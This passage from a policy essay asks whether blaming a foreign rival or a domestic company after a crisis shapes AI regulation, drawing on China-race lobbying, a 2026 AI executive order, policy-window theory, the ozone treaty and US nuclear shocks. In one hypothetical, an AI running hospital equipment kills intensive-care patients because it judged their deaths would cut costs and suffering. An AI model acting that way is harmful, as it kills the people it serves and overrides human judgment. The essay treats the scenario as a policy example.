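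The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, documents similar campaigns against other laws. In 2021 an industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former senior defence officials signed a letter making much the same case, and Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or otherwise linked to large technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce used the AI race to argue against parts of a federal privacy bill. Transformer describes a similar campaign in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. The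 companies opposed all of these proposals, which otherwise had little in common.

People sometimes cite the same threat to support opposite policies. The Biden administration cited competition with China when it restricted exports of advanced chips. David Sacks, until recently President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese systems to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Nvidia, which sells such chips, called the export controls misguided. At an event that Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) covered, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that selling the chips to China was mortgaging America's future. Lisa Su, whose company AMD makes chips, agreed that the most advanced ones should stay under control but wanted to spread American technology abroad. The policies the chipmakers favor would let them sell more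 chips, but both sides want America to stay ahead. Interests may determine the means while fear of the rival sets the general direction, which is all that the claim requires.

### An order that Trump postponed and then signed

The clearest recent example began in 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, raised fears about AI systems that could find and exploit software flaws. The White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as about as mild as such an order could be. Companies could volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release, and the text expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. On May 21, the White House canceled the signing ceremony roughly three hours before it was due to start. Sacks had called the president that morning, reportedly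 to warn that voluntary review might turn into licensing in practice, slow American companies and let China take the lead.

Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. But a source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to him, and Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, names Zuckerberg and Sacks as key figures in the lobbying. If the source was right, Trump would have backed off the AI executive order anyway, and China was a respectable reason to give in public.

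Twelve days later he signed a version of the order that, Fortune (2026) reports, lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. China had not become a weaker competitor in the meantime. The race argument may have helped to shorten the review, but it could not stop the order once others in the administration, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wanted it. Both the delay and the signing fit a struggle between factions better than a president's response to a culprit.

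People who want regulation also choose whom to blame. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures close to Trump's movement, already deeply suspicious of Silicon Valley, urged him to make testing compulsory. After an AI disaster, they would have as strong a reason to blame the company as Sacks would have to blame China. The same caution applies to researchers and journalists. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's China policy.

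### Sincere belief and a real rival

An obvious objection is that China really is a rival. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes China as a bogeyman for opponents of slowing down, but it also reports congressional testimony by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Chinese ambitions deserve a serious American response. Chan said that China is running several AI races at once, and recommended export controls, help with building data centres and support for open-source models. There has also been some real Chinese interference. According to AEI, a conservative think tank, OpenAI found an influence operation from China that tried to exploit American worries about data centres, though it had no meaningful reach. The suggestion that China was substantially behind the opposition to data centres, which experts told Capelouto was far-fetched,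 exaggerated the role of a real influence effort.

Many advocates also seem to mean what they say. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes reporting that Biden's senior officials were unusually blunt in private about their main aim, which was to keep China from winning. Private remarks are better evidence of belief than speeches, although these officials were talking to journalists. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the May order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but accepted that someone could sincerely think 90 days was too long in a fast-moving race. Even Abiri treats national security concerns as central to the argument, alongside commercial ones.

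The sceptics' view can still hold if the people who warn about China are sincere. A company can hire or fund somebody who already believes that China is the greatest danger, and people find it easy to believe an argument that helps them. A threat that was not real at first can also have real effects. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race to superintelligence if the story that it is already racing takes hold. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people linked to the United States constructed and promoted almost all of that story.

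A more serious objection is that lobbyists probably wouldn't keep blaming China if it made no difference. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour AI regulation change their tone when he brings up China, according to the online foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft. In the same article, the journalist Shakeel Hashim, now editor of Transformer, says that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Andreessen is not a neutral witness, and Hashim is inferring the effect from the lobbyists' persistence. But if they are right, interests choose whom to blame and blame then changes policy, so the sceptics and the claim they dispute could both be partly correct. To refute that claim, the sceptics have to show that policy would have been the same without the blame.

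### What the order of events should show

The two views predict different sequences.

| | Blame drives policy | Interests choose whom to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Crisis, blame, proposal | Proposal, crisis, blame |
| Who blames the rival | Anyone the evidence convinces, whatever they wanted before | Mostly people who already wanted to build faster or avoid rules |
| If the accepted culprit changes | Support for the policy changes | Supporters keep the policy and find a new reason |

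Dated documents can help to settle the first row. In 2024 Trump was already promising to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. He did so in January 2025, on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said R1 showed the repeal had been right. DeepSeek's success could not have caused a promise Trump had made the year before, so in this case the rival was a justification added afterward.

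The dates alone can't show whether the policy or the fear of China came first for Build American AI, an advocacy group with industry backing. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October 2025 that the group would campaign for federal rather than state regulation. By May 2026, it was reportedly paying social media influencers to warn about Chinese AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relayed an investigation by WIRED. From these reports, the policy seems to have come first. But Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that raised the subject of China from the start. Fortune (2025) reported in August 2025 that the fund's founding statement opposed policies that would let China gain superiority in AI. The fund's network later ran an advertisement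 for a Texas congressional candidate that, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), promised investment to "defeat China" without explicitly mentioning AI.

A change of culprit reveals more when people's positions are already on record. This was the case in 2016, when federal investigators declared that the fertiliser explosion in West, Texas, was a crime. The sceptics would expect opponents of new safety rules to welcome the announcement, supporters to look for another justification, and few people to change sides. Dates can also rule out some explanations. If the White House's September 2026 response to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, included measures from the May draft order, blame for the breach did not produce those measures.

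Almost every policy has an earlier version, so an old draft is not enough to show that interests chose whom to blame. A bill may have sat in committee for years until a crisis gave it a majority. The useful evidence is whether legislators who had taken no position beforehand moved towards building when they heard that a rival was responsible, and towards rules when they heard that a company was.

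## The view that institutions and ready remedies matter more than blame

People who hold this third view think that the policy response to a crisis depends mainly on the proposals, public bodies and political majorities that exist when it strikes. If nobody has drafted a bill, no agency could enforce one, or too few legislators would vote for it, it may hardly matter whether they blame a foreign state or a company.

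### Solutions that wait for problems

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known version of this view in a 1984 book about the US federal government. He described three streams of activity that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, officials and the public notice some bad conditions and ignore many others. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest groups work on proposals, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups, which determine whether people in power have a reason and a chance to act. Major change becomes possible when all three meet during a brief "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress in *Multiple streams analysis* that most windows close before anyone can use them.

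Kingdon argued that the solution often comes before the problem. Public attention moves quickly but a workable law takes a long time to write, so specialists have to prepare it in advance. They pass a proposal around and trim it until it looks feasible, affordable and acceptable to elected politicians. Then what Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur waits for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon took this idea from a 1972 theory of how organisations make decisions, which described "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

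These waiting advocates resemble the lobbyists who blame China for whatever they already oppose. But Kingdon thought the content of proposals mattered as well as the power of the people behind them, and a strong lobby can still fail if its proposal is unworkable or comes before there are enough votes to pass it. He also left some room for blame. Cairney and Zahariadis list blaming a social group among the ways to get attention for a problem. Blame might therefore help open a policy window, but which policy is adopted would depend on the proposals available at the time.

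The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 shows that an opportunity for new policy can arise without a disaster or a culprit. The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act, so legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to an existing bill. Governments had no comparable draft treaty, and the international summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced only a non-binding declaration.

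The main weakness of Kingdon's theory is that a historian who knows a law passed can always say that the streams had met. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that Kingdon's book has more than 30,000 citations, but they also report a common criticism that researchers use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. A fair test would list the available bills, agencies and likely votes before the crisis, then check whether the list predicted the response.

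### Why similar disasters have different results

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied sudden, fairly rare events that cause or threaten harm and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He called these focusing events. In the 1990s he compared American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect on politics depended partly on how well organised the people concerned with each danger were. Scientists and engineers who wanted safer buildings could use an earthquake to argue for them. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and the debate after them was mostly about relief. Earthquakes and hurricanes both have natural causes, so a difference in the culprit cannot easily explain this result.

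Larger disasters do not reliably produce better policy either. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, examined 85 countries over eight years. Neither the number of natural disasters nor their severity, measured by deaths, economic losses and people affected, was generally associated with improvements in policies to reduce disaster risk. The comparison accounted for countries' incomes, earlier policies and type of hazard. This is good evidence against the idea that damage alone forces governments to act, but weaker evidence for Kingdon's view, because it does not show that the countries that improved were those with proposals ready.

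Boin and 't Hart (2022), in *From crisis to reform?*, conclude from research including Birkland's that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change. To use a crisis for reform, leaders need a coherent programme, plenty of resources, powerful supporters outside government and a public that agrees with them. The 1953 flood that devastated the Dutch province of Zeeland led to an expensive network of sea defences after a fairly unpolitical inquiry, without a large fight over blame. Japan's 2011 nuclear disaster led Germany to change its energy policy, partly because German supporters of nuclear power were already losing credibility.

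Boin and 't Hart still consider blame relevant. They argue that leaders who successfully blame outside forces, including foreign powers, make reform less likely because the causes then seem beyond the reach of domestic policy. This fits half of the claim about blame, since it explains why a foreign culprit might protect a technology company from new rules but gives no reason to expect the government to build faster.

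### Five conditions for an international agreement

One comparison of past warning shots, made with AI in mind, applies Kingdon's reasoning to treaties. The cases include Three Mile Island, which led to no international agreement, and Chernobyl, which led to two within five months. The others are the damage to the ozone layer and COVID-19, with the earlier outbreaks of SARS and Ebola as background. The comparison suggests that agreement is likelier under five conditions:

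- An established body already has the expertise and diplomatic standing to bring governments together.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' interests are reasonably well aligned.
- A technical or legal response is available.

Clear attribution is only one of the five conditions, and it concerns what caused the harm more than who deserves blame. COVID-19 met some of the conditions but not others. The World Health Organization (WHO) already existed and the disease crossed every border. But scientists could not agree whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, the United States and China turned the question into a political dispute, and rich countries competed for vaccines. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic agreement of 2025, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. After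 SARS in 2003, they took only about two years to strengthen countries' duties to report outbreaks, but they were revising regulations that already existed.

Four main cases are too few to establish five conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and the cases can cover at most four. The cases are also not a random sample of disasters, since they were chosen partly because they are well documented and often come up in discussions of AI. The conditions come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. Some of them overlap, since harm that crosses borders tends to align governments' interests. A harder test would be to look for crises that met all five conditions and still produced no treaty.

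The comparison is also limited as evidence about blame because it measures success by whether governments reached an agreement. A crisis that led them to race and one that they ignored would both count as failures. The list is more useful as advice about what to prepare. By that standard, preparation for an AI crisis is poor, because no international body yet combines technical knowledge of AI with the authority to convene rival governments, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did for nuclear accidents.

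### Was the remedy for the ozone layer ready?

The international response to ozone depletion is the most popular example of preparation. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone, which shields life from harmful ultraviolet radiation. In March 1985 the Vienna Convention gave the UN Environment Programme the power to start negotiations on limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a seasonal "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits the convention with making an immediate response possible, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

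The legal framework was ready before the replacement chemicals were. DuPont, a major CFC producer, had argued for years that new rules should wait for better science, but in September 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit. It had published findings on possible substitutes in 1980, but estimated that selling them in volume would take roughly five more years, and only if regulation or the market gave companies an incentive. In 1988, after governments had signed the protocol, company officials still put alternatives for refrigeration at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how producers then competed for the market in substitutes. It seems to have been enough that companies expected a replacement, and the treaty gave them a reason to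 finish developing it.

The cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was not settled either. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the Senate that during the negotiations most scientists had regarded the hole as an anomaly, since it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. According to Benedick's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), CFCs were not implicated beyond dispute until March 1988, six months after the signing. Governments later sped up the phase-out and extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. Proof may therefore have mattered more for how strict the rules became than for whether governments adopted any.

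The Antarctic ozone hole may not even have been the warning that produced the Montreal Protocol. Benedick calls the protocol preventive action against a speculative danger, though as a negotiator he has some reason to emphasize his own side's foresight. DuPont attributed its change of position to renewed growth in CFC production and to computer models, and did not mention Antarctica.

The ozone case also fits the other two views. People blamed a product and governments regulated it, as the view about blame predicts, since suspicion can drive policy before there is proof. Interests played a part too. Benedick says that American negotiators came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The treaty became much easier to agree once leading companies supported it. Preparation probably helped, but blame, interests and institutions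 all favoured regulation, so we cannot tell from this one success which mattered most.

### Does a disaster teach an unprepared public?

Preparation can also mean preparing the public. The founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, argues that people recognise a disaster as a warning only if they already have some idea of the danger it points to.

She imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. The news emerges one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some are debating whether doctors should have kept the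 patients alive. By contrast, ChatGPT's fluency alarmed her enough that she left her job and started the campaign within months, because she had followed arguments about language and AI for years. She concludes that campaigners should spend the time before a disaster persuading people, which they would need to do even if no disaster came.

Kingdon similarly argued that a major event may not hold officials' attention unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds". If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book that calls for a halt to the race towards superintelligence, contrasts two crises. Experts had warned about lax laboratory safety before COVID-19, but even the possibility of a laboratory leak did not lead to a global ban on the riskiest virus research. Some American officials had wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq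 before the September 11 attacks, and they used the attacks to do so although Iraq had not carried them out. According to the supplement, AI companies are likely to be equally prepared. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the companies could argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

Others think a large enough accident would overcome these obstacles. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and prominent campaigner for AI safety, told NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could make world leaders act. He said the head of an AI company had privately described such a disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the same unnamed executive thought the alternative was that governments would not step in at all.

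An executive's private guess is weak evidence, but the argument is reasonable. A very large disaster could hold attention long enough for investigators to establish the cause and for legislators to write a law from scratch. Nohrstedt and colleagues' results count against a steady relationship between damage and reform, but they do not rule out a threshold for reform that few disasters reach. Governments may also learn less from familiar hazards such as floods than from the first disaster of a new kind. But scale creates pressure to act without making any particular remedy more suitable. A government that had prepared only for cyberwar could respond to a catastrophe with a larger cyberwar programme.

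*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists a ready response among its criteria but leaves it out when grading events, because readiness depends little on the event itself. This makes sense for comparing events, but if Kingdon is right, an identical event a year later could deserve a different grade if somebody had written a bill by then.

### Three predictions for one attack

Suppose a foreign government uses an American AI model to find flaws in the control systems of US power companies, then cuts off electricity to several states for a week. This could become a double-blame case, since the model's developer and the power companies are American. The three views lead to different predictions.

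| | Blame sets the direction | Interests choose whom to blame | Institutions and remedies matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely response | More money for AI-powered defence and attack, with few new duties for the developer if anger stays on the foreign state | Companies cite the attacker to oppose rules, safety groups cite the model to demand them, and the stronger side wins | Agencies expand what they already do, and Congress passes whichever bills are ready and have the votes |
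| If investigators find that a power company's own AI caused the blackout | Support moves from building to regulation | The same groups demand the same policies for new reasons | The same measures go ahead, unless the discovery puts another agency in charge |
| What would change the outcome | A different culprit | A different balance of power between the groups | Different drafts, agencies or majorities before the attack |

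On the third view, new rules for power companies would be likely whoever was responsible for the attack. The United States already has mandatory cybersecurity standards for the power grid, and officials can tighten a standard faster than they can create a regulator. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would also have plans and budgets ready. Duties for AI developers would be less certain, but more likely in late 2026 than in 2022, when neither the White House's vetting process nor the Senate's approval bill existed. The same attack by the same state could have led to much less AI regulation in 2022.

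Comparing countries would test this view better than comparing culprits. If the same foreign state used the same AI model to attack power grids in the United States and the European Union, both publics could blame the same culprit. If both then responded by building AI faster, that would support the claim that blame shapes policy. If European officials tightened the AI Act while American officials mainly expanded their cyber forces, that would favour the view that institutions and ready remedies matter more, though differences in military power and in the size of the two AI industries could also explain it.

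Blame and readiness are also hard to separate over longer periods. Governments often create agencies and draft laws in response to crises, so a country that has spent years blaming foreign hackers will probably have more plans for cyberwar than for AI licensing. Those plans may determine how it responds to the next blackout before anyone knows who caused it, but the country will have made them partly because it blamed foreign hackers for earlier attacks.

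## Nuclear shocks: do different culprits bring different policies?

Between 1949 and 1986 the United States faced six large nuclear shocks. Americans blamed some on the Soviet Union and others on their own government or industry, so the culprit varied while the country and the broad technology stayed the same. Four shocks concerned weapons or the rockets that could carry them, and two were accidents at power stations. A government has a stake in its own weapons that it does not have in any particular company's reactor, so the fairest comparisons are among the weapons shocks and between the two accidents.

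### The Soviet atomic test

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. The test harmed no Americans and Moscow did not announce it, so American officials had to infer it from radioactive debris in the air. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons, reports that nearly all the experts were convinced by mid-September that the Soviets had tested a bomb. Defence Secretary Louis Johnson preferred to side with the 5% who were not. When President Truman told the public on September 23, he said that scientists had always expected the American monopoly to end, and he repeated his support for international control of atomic energy. Most newspapers were equally calm. The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, was more combative, and told reporters that the country had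 to do everything necessary to stay ahead, according to Papers Past's *U.S. STEPS UP PRODUCTION OF ATOM BOMBS*.

The government then made two decisions to build faster. The first, to enlarge the plants that made uranium and plutonium for bombs, was coming anyway. In July 1949, a month before the test, Truman wrote in *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)* that the armed forces would soon ask for new plants costing about $300 million, and he appointed a committee to decide whether the country needed them. When the AEC's commissioners discussed the committee's draft report on September 14, the Soviet test was still so secret that the draft could only hint at it. Truman approved the expansion on October 19. Hewlett and Duncan write that the test was an impressive new argument for the proposal, but the proposal was nearly finished by then. Truman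 decided not to ask Congress for the money at once, partly because a rushed request would have made him look more alarmed than he was.

The other decision was to pursue the hydrogen bomb, which officials called the Super. It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more, so the only limit on the explosion was what an aircraft or ship could carry. Scientists had suggested the idea during the war, but most physicists at Los Alamos, the main weapons laboratory, worked on ordinary atomic bombs, which were much easier to test, according to the Nuclear Museum. Truman does not seem to have heard of the Super until October 1949, after AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss had lunch with a White House aide. Strauss had just written a memorandum calling for a "quantum jump" in weapons to win back the American lead.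 In his November *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss said he believed this memorandum had set off the debate.

Supporters of the Super were already looking for an opportunity. The physicist Edward Teller had been interested in it for years, and his colleagues Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez flew to Washington to lobby for it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, wrote to a friend that the congressional committee on atomic energy had wanted "something tangible to chew on" ever since Truman's announcement, and had now found it.

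The General Advisory Committee (1949), the AEC's panel of outside scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. It thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but that nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it. Six members wanted an unconditional promise not to build it. They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide, that building it would not stop the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate with. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise, and thought the United States would probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. However, the committee still wanted a build-up of other nuclear weapons, and the same report urged the AEC to study ways of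 making more bomb material and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

The politicians and officials were divided. Lilienthal told Truman that he and two of the other four commissioners opposed developing the bomb at that time (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs, Foreign Economic Policy*). Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) thought it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

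Truman decided to continue work on the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950, in a meeting of about ten minutes. He told his advisers that the country should never use such weapons but had to make them because of Soviet behaviour. He also complained that a senator had made a quiet review impossible by talking about the bomb in public. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

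The hydrogen bomb supports the claim much better than the production plants do. John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, said that military leaders had seen no need for a superweapon before September 23. Manley opposed the bomb and may have exaggerated, but Truman's ignorance of it suggests that it was not a priority. Officials were moved mostly by the fear of falling behind, since the Soviet test had not hurt anybody. That fear depended on which country had the weapon. When Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, American officials saw no need to build faster.

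Other events added to the pressure for a nuclear buildup. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought that the Communist victory in China made demands for bigger weapons hard to resist. In October 1950, after North Korea had invaded the South, Truman approved another expansion of the plants. It cost $1.4 billion, about as much as all the facilities the Manhattan Project built during the war.

### Castle Bravo and the fallout

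On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute very little. Instead, fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that greatly strengthened the reaction. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the official danger zone. All 23 of its crew became ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

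Most people blamed the American government. Strauss, who by then chaired the AEC, blamed the wind and said publicly that the boat must have been inside the danger zone. According to the diary of President Eisenhower's press secretary, Strauss also suggested in private that the boat was a Communist spy ship. That would have made the victims agents of the rival, but there was no evidence for the idea and it never became widely accepted. The United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability.

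A movement against testing grew quickly. A month after the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and by the following year more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In the United States, Adlai Stevenson proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests during his 1956 presidential campaign.

The United States kept testing, exploding another hydrogen bomb before the end of March 1954. In June the National Security Council rejected a moratorium after advisers concluded that a halt would not benefit the country. The AEC enlarged the danger zone and took more care over the weather, but large test series followed in 1956, 1957 and 1958. Stevenson lost heavily, although he would probably have lost anyway.

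The response was weak partly because the government itself was the culprit. The AEC both ran the tests and judged whether they were safe, so no separate regulator could punish it. The people harmed most could not vote in American elections. Nor did anyone have a workable plan for verifying a test ban. American officials also did not want to stop testing while their rival caught up, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb with some thermonuclear fuel in August 1953.

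### Sputnik and the testing moratorium

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. It carried no weapon, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could probably also deliver a nuclear warhead to the United States. As in 1949, the Soviet Union had demonstrated a new capability without harming anyone.

The response looks like pure acceleration. The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency in February 1958. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA in July, and the agency opened in October with a budget of about $340 million. The National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. The administration asked Congress for more than $1 billion in extra military spending, much of it for missiles, bomber bases and early warning. NATO agreed that some European members would host American missiles.

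Some of this was reorganisation. According to NASA, 8,000 of its first 8,240 staff came from an older aviation research body, and Eisenhower transferred money to it from existing space programmes. Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, told the Senate soon after Sputnik that the government had not accelerated its rocket programmes and did not need to. Eisenhower was unenthusiastic about racing to the moon, remarking that "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". He relented somewhat when a Republican senator pointed out how much prestige the country would gain. Congress and the press were much keener, so blaming the rival does not seem to have determined what the president wanted.

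Congress's new education law is better evidence that a rival can change votes. The Senate had passed federal aid for education in three Congresses, and the House had killed it each time, according to an account quoted in STS Infrastructures. WBHM's *How an Alabama Congressman Got the Government to Help Pay for College* explains that Southern states feared the money would bring pressure to desegregate their schools. Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama was sponsoring a scholarship plan, and an aide recalls in WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that Elliott's team was holding education hearings when Sputnik went up. Elliott told them to hurry home because this was their chance.

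A Senate clerk then suggested promoting the bill as a defence measure, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and its sponsors renamed it. The opening section of the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (U.S. Congress, 1958) refers to a "present emergency". The sponsors had wanted the policy long before Sputnik, which fits the sceptics' view that interests determine who gets blamed. But similar bills had repeatedly failed, and this one passed within a year of Sputnik, so blaming the Soviet Union probably won it some votes.

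The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons on October 31, 1958, less than 13 months after Sputnik. The Soviet Union joined them a few days later, and the moratorium lasted until the Soviets resumed testing in September 1961. The timing of this first real pause in the arms race is surprising if blaming a rival makes restraint less likely.

Sputnik may even have helped to bring it about. One of Eisenhower's first responses was to appoint a science adviser, James Killian, and move a committee of scientists into the White House. Until then, he had relied heavily on Strauss and the weapons laboratories for advice about testing, and they opposed a ban. In spring 1958, a panel led by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had refused to join Teller's project in 1949, reported that a detection network could catch all but fairly small explosions. That summer, experts from both sides met in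 Geneva and agreed on an outline for such a network.

Still, the older shock probably mattered more. The movement that grew after the *Lucky Dragon* had kept fallout in the news for four years. Moscow had announced its own halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, which made Washington look like the obstacle. A pause also suited the United States because it believed its warheads were better.

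The American arsenal also grew at a similar rate after both shocks. It had about 1,700 warheads in 1954, 5,500 in 1957 and 18,600 in 1960, so it grew by a factor of 3.3 in the three years after Castle Bravo and 3.4 in the three years after Sputnik. The absolute increase was much larger after Sputnik, but most of the material came from plants that Truman had ordered years earlier, so looking only at the years after 1957 would greatly overstate Sputnik's effect on the build-up.

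### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy went on television to blame Moscow for putting the missiles there in secret and lying about them. Moscow, in turn, objected to American missiles in Turkey, placed there under a NATO decision that followed Sputnik, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove them. But the American public had no doubt that Moscow was responsible for the crisis.

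In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. In August, together with Britain, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, less than a year after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

The treaty was largely ready before the crisis. In August 1962, two months before Kennedy's speech, Britain and the United States proposed a similar ban at talks in Geneva. The proposal left out underground tests, which avoided the dispute over inspections on Soviet territory that had blocked a complete ban. Moscow rejected it but accepted much the same terms a year later. American officials had also discussed a hotline before the crisis, but the need became obvious when they took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a message from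 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

This fits the view that ready remedies matter, but a ready treaty had not been enough in August. The crisis seems to have made both leaders more willing to sign. In the restraint model's terms, it made the shared danger look so much worse that the danger outweighed the loss of trust. The peaceful ending may also have restored some trust, since each leader had seen the other back away from war.

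The American arsenal kept growing, from about 25,500 warheads in 1962 to a peak of 31,300 in 1967. Kennedy had won the military's support for the treaty partly by promising to keep testing underground, and the United States conducted more tests after 1963 than in all the years before. The treaty therefore did more to address the 1954 complaint about fallout than the 1962 complaint about missiles. However, Kennedy's administration had planned most of its new missiles before the crisis, so the growth in the arsenal is not good evidence that the crisis accelerated the build-up.

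The claim fits the Soviet response better. Many Soviet officials blamed their retreat on American nuclear superiority, and the diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov is said to have told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. It had begun designing some of them before the crisis, so humiliation over Cuba was probably only part of the reason for the buildup.

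### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began when a pump failed and a valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought there was too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply and part of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but officials contradicted one another and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about safety problems and a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had come out 12 days before the accident.

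Nobody suspected a foreign government. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported that October. It found that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it also blamed their training, the confusing control room and a widespread belief that plants were already safe enough. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, and the company that designed both reactors had not passed on a clear warning. The commission was just as critical of the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

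The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for several months and later required better training, improved control rooms and stronger emergency plans. Kemeny's commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept all five but gave the chairman more power. In December 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected members' plants and compared their performance. Companies had a strong reason to police one another, since they had just seen how much an accident at one plant could harm them all.

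Some of this was already under way, since the NRC had begun stationing inspectors permanently at plants in 1978. But the industry institute was new, and many of the detailed requirements came out of the investigations, so the government was not simply passing rules it had already prepared. This makes Three Mile Island the clearest nuclear example of a crisis blamed on the maker leading to regulation.

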